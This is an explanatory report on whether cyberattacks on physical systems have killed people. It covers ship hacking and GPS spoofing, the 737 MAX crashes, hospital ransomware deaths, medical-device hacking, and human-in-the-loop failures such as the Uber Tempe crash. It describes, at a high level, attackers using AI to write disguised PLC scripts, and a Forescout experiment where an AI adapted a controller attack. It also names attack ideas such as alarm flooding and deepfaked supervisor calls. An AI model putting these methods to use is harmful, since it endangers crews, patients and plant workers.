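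US agencies were tracking cyberthreats to nearly 20 ships in September (The Straits Times' *US tracking cyberthreats against nearly 20 ships worldwide*). An official at CISA said that month that hackers did not seem to have taken control of the ships targeted in late August. By November, the number of ships had risen to as many as 50. NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties* (2026) quotes an official who said the attackers "could have impacted" propulsion, steering, navigation and cargo systems, but gave no example of them doing so. The FBI and Coast Guard still had no reports of operational disruption or danger to crews.

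Some crews became suspicious because email stopped working or they could not log in, and at least one ship lost communications for a long time. Others did not know they had been attacked, according to Mint's *US eyes Iran as possible culprit in dozens of new cyberattacks against ships*. The crews who became suspicious had noticed problems with office systems, not machinery, so an intruder who left the email alone might have gone unnoticed for longer.

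Nobody has established who was responsible. Officials said Iran was a primary suspect and Russia another possibility, but a Trump administration official said there was no evidence of Iranian involvement and called four of the attacks "minor" (Gulf News' *Cyber threats targeting 50 ships spark fears of escalating US-Iran conflict*).

### When a ship cannot just drift

Experts disagree about how much harm such access could do. The shipping analyst Lars Jensen called the idea of hackers driving a ship into a bridge a "Hollywood scenario", because ships have manual overrides. Lee thinks attackers could realistically run a ship aground. Quinton DuBose, a former Coast Guard cyber official, doubts that anyone could steer a supertanker remotely but thinks attackers could disrupt a system that the crew need to handle the ship safely.

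DuBose's view fits the accident record best. In March 2024, the container ship Dali lost electrical power as it left Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge about four minutes later. Nobody had interfered with the ship. The crew and two pilots aboard briefly restored power, dropped an anchor and radioed a warning that let police stop traffic, but six road workers on the bridge died. If the ship had lost power in the middle of the Atlantic, the same crew might have had days to repair it. An attacker could cause a similar collision without steering a ship, just by cutting its power near a bridge.

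Manual overrides are valuable if there is enough time to use them. Svante Einarsson, head of cybersecurity at the ship advisory firm DNV, told Bloomberg that most vessels can fall back on other systems and continue operating. The crew still has to notice the fault and switch systems before the ship reaches an obstacle.

Stopping may also leave a dangerous cargo unattended. A liquefied natural gas carrier has to manage the gas that constantly boils off in its tanks, even when the ship is stopped. In 2026, a gas carrier from Louisiana sat idle off Italy and then turned back towards Spain. Crew members alleged that attackers had compromised its tank pressure controls. The Italian coast guard reported only a malfunction in systems that monitor the cargo, and could not determine the cause (Mondaq's *Recent Cyber Incidents Underscore The Need For Maritime Cybersecurity Compliance*). For now, the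 incident counts as an unexplained fault rather than an attack.

### False positions at sea and in the air

Attackers can interfere with the navigation of a ship or an aircraft without getting into its computers. Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can jam them by drowning them out. Jamming is usually obvious because the position disappears. Spoofing replaces the real signals with false ones, so the position looks normal but is wrong.

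Suppose an autopilot keeps a ship on a planned line, and a false signal makes the ship seem to drift left at one metre per second. The autopilot steers right to compensate. After ten minutes the ship is 600 metres off course, but the chart display shows it on the line. As with the false depth reading at the water tank, the automation and the person watching it rely on the same bad data. An officer can discover the error by checking the radar or taking a bearing on a lighthouse.

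In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea. The maritime data company Windward linked the grounding to GPS interference because the ship's reported position had been jumping to impossible locations. A month later, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided and caught fire near the Strait of Hormuz, where interference was also widespread. The coast guard of the United Arab Emirates evacuated Adalynn's 24 crew. The Emirati authorities blamed a misjudgement aboard one of the ships. Interference may have contributed, but this has not been established.

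The problem grew when war with Iran began in February 2026. Windward reported that interference had affected more than 1,100 ships in and around the Gulf within a day, making some appear to be on land. Almost all of these ships avoided accidents, which suggests that crews usually cope when they know their position is unreliable. An error of 600 metres is much harder to spot than a false position on land.

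Aircraft have more ways to check their position, including ground beacons, air traffic controllers with radar, and inertial systems that measure the plane's own motion. In January 2025, a Ryanair flight from London broke off its landing at Vilnius because of interference. The crew could not stop, but they had enough fuel and height to divert to Warsaw.

It is less certain that jamming affected a better-known flight, which carried the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to Plovdiv, Bulgaria, in August 2025. Early reports said that jamming had forced the pilots to circle for an hour and use paper maps. The tracking service Flightradar24 found that the plane had reported good satellite signals throughout and had taken only nine minutes longer than scheduled. Bulgarian officials later said they had no evidence of jamming on that flight.

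Spoofing may leave an aircraft less protected against hitting high ground, even if the crew copes well. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, reported in 2024 that spoofing had caused false warnings to pull up, because the system that warns of high ground uses the satellite position. A pilot who has heard several false warnings over the same region may hesitate when one is real. Crews who switch the system off to avoid the distraction also lose the real warnings.

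### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

In the worst recent example of automation acting on false data, 346 people died in two crashes that involved no attacker. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, one sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high. An automatic system called MCAS relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

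The pilots were present, trained and trying to intervene. On the Indonesian flight, the captain countered the system more than 20 times before the plane crashed, about 12 minutes after take-off. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor moving the tail surface, which was the recommended response, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

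Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. A US House committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The pilots in the crashes also had to deal with several other warnings caused by the same sensor. In terms of the timing condition, Boeing underestimated how long pilots would take to detect the fault and decide what to do, and the plane's speed then made it harder to act.

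Another crew had saved the same Indonesian aircraft the day before. The faulty sensor had also triggered MCAS on that flight, but a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor and completed the flight. Human intervention is a poor basis for a protection layer when its success varies this much between crews.

The crashes show what can happen when an automatic system receives false data, but not how easily an attacker could supply it. The sensor was a small vane on the outside of the aircraft, wired to its computers, and nobody has shown publicly that a person on the ground could falsify its reading. Satellite signals are far easier to falsify, but an airliner does not normally use them to determine whether its nose is too high. Boeing's redesigned system compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. This protects against a false reading from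 one vane, but not against an attacker who could make both give the same false reading.

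## Has a cyberattack killed anyone, and how likely are such deaths?

Cyberattacks on hospitals have very probably killed patients by cutting staff off from the records, tests and monitors they needed. But as of December 2026, no government, court or accident investigator has publicly confirmed that anyone has died because an attacker's false commands or data made an automatic system act dangerously. Full automation mainly increases the danger from such commands and data. In an attacked hospital, doctors and nurses still make the decisions, but may make them too late or without vital information.

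### Three deaths during hospital attacks

A cyberattack on University Hospital Düsseldorf in September 2020 probably did not cause a patient's death, although news reports called hers the first death from a cyberattack. Ransomware, which locks computer systems until the victim pays, crippled the hospital, and it stopped accepting emergency patients. An ambulance therefore took the patient, a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery), to Wuppertal. The detour delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died soon afterwards (Teichmann, 2025, *Cyberangriffe auf Kliniken*).

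Prosecutors considered charging the hackers with negligent manslaughter. But according to *Fact check* (Pressman, 2020), Markus Hartmann, Cologne's chief public prosecutor, concluded that "the delay was of no relevance to the final outcome" and that the patient's illness alone had killed her. Teichmann says only that prosecutors dropped the case because they could not prove causation with the necessary certainty, but Hartmann's own words are better evidence of what he concluded.

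Prosecutors need to show that a particular patient would have lived without the attack, which can be impossible even when attacks do kill people. Suppose that 40 in 100 patients with some emergency survive if they reach the nearest hospital, but only 30 do if they arrive an hour late. Of 100 delayed patients, 70 die, and 60 of those would have died anyway. The delay killed ten people, but there is only a one in seven chance that it killed any particular one of the 70.

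An Alabama lawsuit over a baby's death ended before a court could decide what caused it. Nicko Silar was born with the umbilical cord around her neck at Springhill Medical Center in July 2019, during a ransomware attack. She had severe brain damage and died the following year. Her mother, Teiranni Kidd, sued the hospital and the doctor, arguing that the attack had kept staff from seeing fetal monitoring results that should have prompted an emergency caesarean. Forsythe-Stephens reports that the lawsuit quoted text messages in which the doctor said she would have operated if she had known about the baby's heart rate.

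The hospital denied wrongdoing, arguing that the doctor knew the systems were down and still judged the delivery safe, and the doctor denied causing any harm (AP, 2021). *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* (McGee, 2024) reports that the hospital and Kidd settled on 15 April 2024, two weeks before the trial was due to start. Kidd went back to court a month later, alleging that the hospital had not paid, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The settlement does not show that the attack caused the death, since hospitals can settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, but the doctor's messages make Kidd's account plausible.

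The strongest official finding linking a cyberattack to a particular patient's death followed the ransomware attack of 3 June 2024 on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The trust that runs King's College Hospital later investigated a patient's unexpected death and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack (BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025)). The trust did not say how much the delay contributed or whether the patient would otherwise have survived.

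The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. The BBC also cites the Health Service Journal's count of nearly 600 related incidents, 170 of which affected patients' care. One of these caused severe harm, 14 moderate harm and the rest low harm. That breakdown has no category for deaths, so the trust may have recognised the link to the death only after its detailed review.

### Ransomware and deaths among Medicare patients

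Researchers can estimate how many people cyberattacks kill without knowing which deaths the attacks caused. In the working paper *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay used Medicare records to study 74 ransomware attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Medicare is the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

Hospitals may turn away the sickest patients during an attack, which would distort a simple comparison of death rates. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. Such patients tend to be sicker than those who have just gone home, so the researchers also compared the two groups at hospitals that were not under attack.

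Suppose that at those other hospitals, 3 in 100 recently discharged patients had died in hospital, compared with 5 in 100 of the patients who were there on the chosen date. If the figures at attacked hospitals were 3 and 6, the attack would account for one extra death per 100 patients. (The records count a death in hospital as a kind of discharge.)

The real estimate was close to that. Deaths rose by 0.77 per 100 patients relative to other hospitals in the same state, and by 1.2 relative to hospitals that attackers hit at least five weeks later. About 3 in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients normally die, and about 4 in 100 die during an attack (SecureWorld, 2024). The ranges below cover both comparisons.

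| Medicare patients | Extra deaths in hospital per 100 patients | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital when staff discovered the attack | 0.77–1.2 | 21–36% |
| The same, in the most disruptive attacks | 1.28–1.87 | 36–55% |
| The same, Black patients only | 2.20–2.27 | 62–73% |
| Admitted in the first week of the attack | 0.43–0.54 | 13–15% |

The effect was larger in the 31 most disruptive attacks, which makes it more likely that the attacks caused the deaths, since more disruption should do more harm. Staffing did not change noticeably, but outpatient revenue from scans and other imaging fell by 44% in the first week. This suggests staff were there but lacked some of their usual tools. Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients who went elsewhere, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths there.

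The headline number makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. The same-state estimate has a P value of 0.07, so if attacks had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time. The comparison with hospitals attacked later gives a bigger effect, but the working paper calls that control group less suitable because most attacks came in 2020 and 2021. The final version appeared in an economics journal in 2026, and its abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), puts the increase at 34–38%.

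The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. One explanation is that some of the patients who died in hospital would otherwise have died a few weeks later, in which case the attacks shortened their lives by only a few weeks. Another is that deaths over a longer period vary more, so an increase of about one per 100 is harder to detect. The study covers only traditional Medicare, so it gives no estimate for babies like Nicko Silar or for most younger adults.

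The researchers estimate that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. Dividing 42 by 0.77% or 67 by 1.2% gives about 5,500 patients in the attacked hospitals, or 34 per hospital, a plausible number. Even if the true effect was only half as large, the attacks would still have killed more than 20 people, although nobody could identify the individual victims.

### Has a false command ever killed anyone?

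False commands have injured people. In Łódź, Poland, in 2008, a 14-year-old boy used a modified television remote control to switch tram points, derailing four trams and injuring 12 people. Nobody died, partly through luck. The equipment carried out his unauthorised commands, as the refrigerators and water controllers did in later attacks.

A cyberattack in Ukraine may have come close to killing people. In January 2024, attackers interfered with heating controllers in Lviv, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for about two days in freezing weather, according to the cybersecurity company Dragos. There were no confirmed deaths. But cold kills frail people mostly through heart attacks, strokes and infections, and a doctor certifying such a death has little reason to link it to a cyberattack.

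In September 2024, pagers and radios exploded in Lebanon and killed dozens of people. A message set off the pagers. Israel had hidden explosives inside the devices before Hezbollah bought them, so this was closer to a remotely triggered bombing than to an attack that made ordinary equipment dangerous. The deaths would count under a definition that includes any death following a malicious signal.

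The French refrigerator fires could have killed people but reportedly injured no one, and the 737 MAX crashes involved false data but no attacker. Intelligence agencies may know of other cases they have not made public, and some deaths from cyberattacks may have been mistaken for accidents.

### Insulin pumps and implanted heart devices

Medical devices would give an attacker the most direct way to kill someone with a false command. An automated insulin pump receives a glucose reading every few minutes and adjusts the dose, even while the patient sleeps. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness and death. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, too quickly for anyone to approve it.

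Researchers have shown that such attacks are technically possible. In 2008, Daniel Halperin and colleagues reprogrammed a defibrillator on a laboratory bench from a few centimetres away and made it deliver a shock. In 2011, Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed that he could interfere with his own insulin pump. Barnaby Jack, another researcher, then controlled a pump from up to 90 metres away. In 2012, he made a defibrillator deliver an 830-volt shock from about 15 metres away.

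None of these researchers attacked a patient. Their methods required an attacker to be fairly close by, so they would be better suited to murdering one person than to killing hundreds. A weakness in a server that updates many devices would be more dangerous, as with the hospital pumps described earlier.

Manufacturers have recalled devices because of these risks. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States. Patients did not need surgery, but they had to visit a clinic for a software update. Based on earlier updates, the chance that the update would make a pacemaker stop working altogether was 0.003%. At that rate, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would disable about 14 of them, at least temporarily, while the patients were in a clinic. Doctors had to weigh this small risk against the risk of an attack, which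 nobody could measure.

Some older Medtronic insulin pumps could not be patched, so in 2019 the company recalled them and offered replacements. It identified about 4,000 US patients who might be using them. Before the recall, two researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, felt the company and the regulator were moving too slowly, so they built a phone app that could send commands to the pumps. Some patients had sought out these old models because the same weakness let them connect home-made software that adjusted their insulin automatically. These patients could lose automation that worked well if they switched to a safer pump.

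The FDA said in both cases that it knew of no confirmed harm to patients from an attack, and no such case has become public since. Recalls are probably recorded more reliably than deaths from attacks, because doctors do not routinely examine insulin pumps or pacemakers after a patient dies. People with diabetes sometimes die in their sleep, so a single murder by hacking an insulin pump could easily go unnoticed.

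Faulty glucose readings have already been linked to deaths without a cyberattack. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors were giving falsely low readings, which could lead patients to eat too much sugar or skip insulin. The company had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. Many of these patients would have been making their own treatment decisions, so the cases are weak evidence about the added danger of automation. But they suggest that false glucose data can seriously harm many people before anyone corrects it.

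### Gartner's forecasts

In July 2021, the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2025 attackers would have weaponised operational technology to "successfully harm or kill humans". No death of this kind had been confirmed by the end of 2025. The prediction is still hard to score because it covers harm as well as death, and the Łódź tram attack had already harmed people 13 years before the prediction.

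Gartner's forecasts from 2020 were easier to test. Baggett (2020), in *Cybersecurity and Safety*, reports predictions that 75% of chief executives would be personally liable for cyber-physical incidents by 2024 and that the financial impact of fatal attacks would exceed $1 billion by 2023. Gartner's own announcement gave the second figure as $50 billion. No fatal attack on physical equipment has been confirmed, so there is no evidence for either amount, and there is no sign that most chief executives became liable.

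Baggett also presented the Düsseldorf case as perhaps the first death from a cyberattack, a month before the prosecutor's conclusion became widely known. Gartner was right that attackers were gaining access to more physical equipment, but it seems to have overestimated how soon they would use that access to kill. This mistake is weak evidence that the danger is small.

### What a lack of confirmed deaths can tell us

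A lack of deaths can rule out a very high risk per attack, but it cannot distinguish a moderate risk from a tiny one. Suppose attackers have interfered with physical equipment 100 times and killed nobody. If each attack had a 3% chance of killing someone, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no deaths in 100 attacks (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), and 500 similar attacks in the following year would include 15 fatal ones on average. The same record would also fit a chance of one in 10,000 per attack.

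Many of the most automated systems have also been in use for only a few years. Take the pressure vessel with no operator, where attacks cause one accident every 10,000 years. If 1,000 companies had each run such a vessel for three years, the expected number of accidents from attacks would be

1,000 × 3 × 0.0001 = 0.3

and the chance of having seen none would be about 74%. Each vessel would be a hundred times more dangerous than the target for an accident that kills several people, but the most likely record would still be a clean one.

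The calculation with 100 attacks also assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones, which is probably its weakest assumption. Ransomware gangs want money, and deaths bring police attention. The Düsseldorf attackers had apparently meant to hit a university, and they handed over the decryption key when the police told them they were endangering patients. Stuxnet's designers seem to have limited the damage to avoid discovery. A government at war or a terrorist group might use the same access to kill people.

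Poor records add to the uncertainty. Many controllers keep few logs, and a fire or explosion can destroy those that exist. Investigators also tend to look first for common causes such as a worn part or human error, as staff did after the first Triton shutdown. If investigators recognised only one in five deaths from attacks, 100 attacks with no recorded deaths would be compatible with a chance of death per attack as high as 15%, instead of 3%.

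Missed cases are probably mostly single deaths, such as a frail person in a cold flat or a patient with an insulin pump. An explosion that killed 50 people would bring a long investigation, and attackers often publicise their attacks. In the more than 15 years since Stuxnet, many governments and criminals have had access to industrial equipment. The lack of a known disaster is reasonable evidence that killing many people this way is difficult, or that few capable attackers have wanted to.

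If ransomware attacks continue, they will almost certainly cause more deaths by disrupting hospital services. The researchers' estimate works out at 7 to 11 deaths a year among traditional Medicare patients alone. A confirmed death from a false command seems fairly unlikely in any single year but much more likely over a decade, as more equipment acts without a person's approval. Nobody has enough data to give a reliable percentage for this risk.

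### How AI changes the attacker's effort

AI could make attacks more frequent by reducing the time and skill they require. In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers and disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), lists water, energy and chemicals among the main targets. The affected models include some safety controllers.

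The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The advisory mentions safety incidents only as a possible result. It also states that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time attackers need, but gives no measurements. Benny Czarny, who runs the security vendor OPSWAT, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) that owners should stop giving attackers a path to critical systems.

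In an experiment, the security company Forescout used AI to adapt a working attack on one industrial controller to a similar model. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. These figures exclude the earlier failed attempts and the pay of the expert who repeatedly steered the AI away from dead ends. Forescout accepts that the same expert could have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

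When the researchers tried to extend the attack, the AI permanently disabled the test controller. An unskilled attacker could make the same mistake in a working plant. Whether anyone got hurt would depend largely on whether the equipment went to a safe state when its controller failed.

The final stage used Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models have appeared since, so repeating the experiment would probably take less help. Forescout expects the cost and the expertise needed to fall, but thinks easier methods are more attractive to attackers for now.

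Neither the advisory nor the experiment shows that AI has made it easier to kill people. After taking control of one device, an attacker would still have to understand the process and defeat the remaining protection layers to blow up the pressure vessel. In earlier work, Forescout needed substantial expertise and effort to devise a way for an attacker to override the safety system of a movable bridge.

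If AI made complete attacks on the vessel ten times as frequent, accidents from attacks would rise from one every 10,000 years to one every 1,000. If AI only helped more people reach the controller and shut it down, the number of explosions might barely change. Forescout measured the effort needed to take over a controller, but nobody has published a similar measurement for the steps that would make the process dangerous.

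## When does a person in the loop fail to help?

The operator in the pressure vessel calculation fails only 1 time in 10, but that figure assumes good conditions, which automation tends to spoil. Operators have little to do for long periods, then have to solve an unusual problem quickly. An attacker who caused the problem may also be deceiving them.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but still leave those operators the tasks that the designers do not know how to automate. These tasks are mostly rare and difficult, such as diagnosing a fault and bringing the process back under control.

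The operators also lose the practice they need for this work. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that someone who has spent years watching the automation may have become a beginner again. In 1983, many of the people supervising automated plants had run them by hand, and she worried that later generations would lack those skills.

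A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that such losses of skill can happen quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI that helps to spot growths in the bowel. When these doctors then worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in about 22% of patients, down from 28% before its introduction. Lost skill is the most likely explanation, though the patients may have differed between the two periods.

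Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge describes workers at manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act before gaining that understanding. The automation may also have hidden the fault while it grew. If a tank leaks slowly, the controller keeps the level steady by pumping more, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the pump reaches its limit.

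*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Elish, 2019) examines several accidents, including the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic one night in 2009, and the autopilot switched itself off. A pilot pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and it hit the ocean a little over four minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. The crew had no training in flying the plane by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot normally flew it there.

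Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice. That spending would reduce the savings for an owner who automated a plant to cut staff costs.

### Watching for rare failures

People also get worse at noticing rare events after watching for about half an hour. In Norman Mackworth's experiments from the 1940s, people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% in the first half hour and more than 25% after that. Bainbridge drew on these experiments when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. "Cannot" is too strong, since people still caught most of the jumps.

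Having other work to do makes the problem worse. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system managed the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures, so competing work seems to have been a large part of the problem. The failures were far more frequent than they would be in a real plant.

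Suppose an AI system sends an operator 200 recommendations a week to approve, and one in 20,800 is dangerous, or about one every two years. An operator who approved everything unread would have a perfect record until the dangerous one appeared, and would have more time for other work. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* calls this kind of rubber-stamping "quasi-automation" and blames companies that give staff too little training or time to decide.

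### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias persists with newer AI tools, but its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result.

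Medicine provides some of the best measurements. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
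|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group was wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. Real products should be wrong less often, but that could also make readers less suspicious of their suggestions.

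A 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a much smaller effect. Participants interpreted each image before they saw the AI's answer. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. Committing to an answer first may have protected them from the AI's errors, although the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison with the mammograms.

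On these figures, the AI feedback would raise average accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 74% of the time (13.4 ÷ 18.2). But average accuracy is a poor guide to security, because an attacker chooses which recommendation to falsify. How well a person protects against an attack depends on how often they reject wrong recommendations, and in the mammogram experiment people usually didn't reject them.

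Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend and who earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Control-room staff have more reason to care about a wrong setpoint than those online participants had to care about their answers.

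But even a person who cares may fail to help if the advice is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when it is harder to verify. The AI's explanations do not reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### How long drivers need to take over

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over from an automated car. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 81 metres in that time. The averages in individual studies ranged from less than a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers with a phone or tablet in their hands were slower.

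After touching the wheel or pedals, a driver still needs time to regain full control of the car. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Drivers in such experiments also usually get a warning to take over. An attack that falsified the car's sensor data might trigger no warning, so the driver would first have to notice the danger unaided.

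It is less clear how much automation distracts drivers. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road while others did not, and that the evidence on workload is also divided.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was on the loop but not watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

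| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg, but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before it acted |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Uber had added the one-second wait to prevent braking for false alarms and to let the driver take over. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash.

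Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 continuous seconds on an earlier pass along the same stretch. But about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system warned that it was disengaging, she took control within three seconds. She could evidently respond quickly to a clear alert, but she did not keep watching for dangers that triggered no alert, a task Bainbridge thought people could not sustain.

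She had little reason to expect trouble, having completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called the result "automation complacency" and noted that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare.

Uber had also removed other safeguards. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing camera. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety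 organisation, also favoured the Volvo system.

When testing resumed, Uber put two people back in each car and left the Volvo's automatic braking on. It also installed a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Who gets the blame?

Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Her lawyers argued that Uber should share the blame and that she had been looking at the company's messaging app while a television show played on her own phone (Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* (2023)). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

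Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its designers.

Vasquez fits this description only partly, because she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But Uber had relied on a kind of attention that decades of research suggested people could not sustain, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors, but the criminal case dealt only with her. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond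 instantly.

A control-room operator might approve a dangerous setpoint because an attacker has falsified the display. The operator's name would appear in the log beside the approval, while evidence of the tampering might take months to find. The system's owner could benefit from keeping an approval step that prevents no accidents, because people could blame the operator instead of the owner.

### What deception adds

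Most of the experiments use mistakes that a careful person could spot. But an attacker can remove the clues, as happened at Natanz, and then closer attention does not help.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 shows that misleading readings can lead operators to the wrong decision even without an attacker. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Elish explains that the operators had no direct indicator of how much water was left and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off pumps that the safety system had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted, although nobody has attributed any deaths directly to the accident.

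An attacker could create a similar flood of alarms on purpose. The petrol tank that overflows after 30 minutes has a valve that takes 10 minutes to reach and close, so the operator has 20 minutes to check alarms. If 100 alarms sound at once, only one is real, and each takes 30 seconds to check, the operator can check 40 in that time. The chance of finding the real alarm in time is 40%, even if the operator never pauses or makes a mistake.

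An attacker who fakes authorisation uses the human check instead of avoiding it. A controller might reject every command that lacks a valid digital signature but accept any setpoint that an operator types in. An attacker who cannot forge the signature may be able to phone the operator in a supervisor's cloned voice and ask for a new setpoint. In a SANS survey on AI threats, one in five respondents had encountered deepfakes aimed at site staff, and its author recommends that a person sign off on safety-related changes, Help Net Security reports. That makes sense if the person confirms the request through a separate channel, for example by ringing the supervisor on a number from a printed list.

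### When people make a good system worse

There is a serious case for keeping people out of decisions that automation handles well. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that the combined performance of people and machines rose with the degree of automation as long as the automation worked (average rank correlation 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). When the automation failed and people had to take over, performance fell with the degree of automation (−0.34). Johnson (2025) describes the same trade-off, with more automation improving routine work and reducing workload but making people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures.

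The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. At the drinking-water tank, a program that forecasts high demand is analysing information, and one that recommends a setpoint of 4.5 metres is choosing what to do. An operator who gets only the forecast still has to work out the setpoint.

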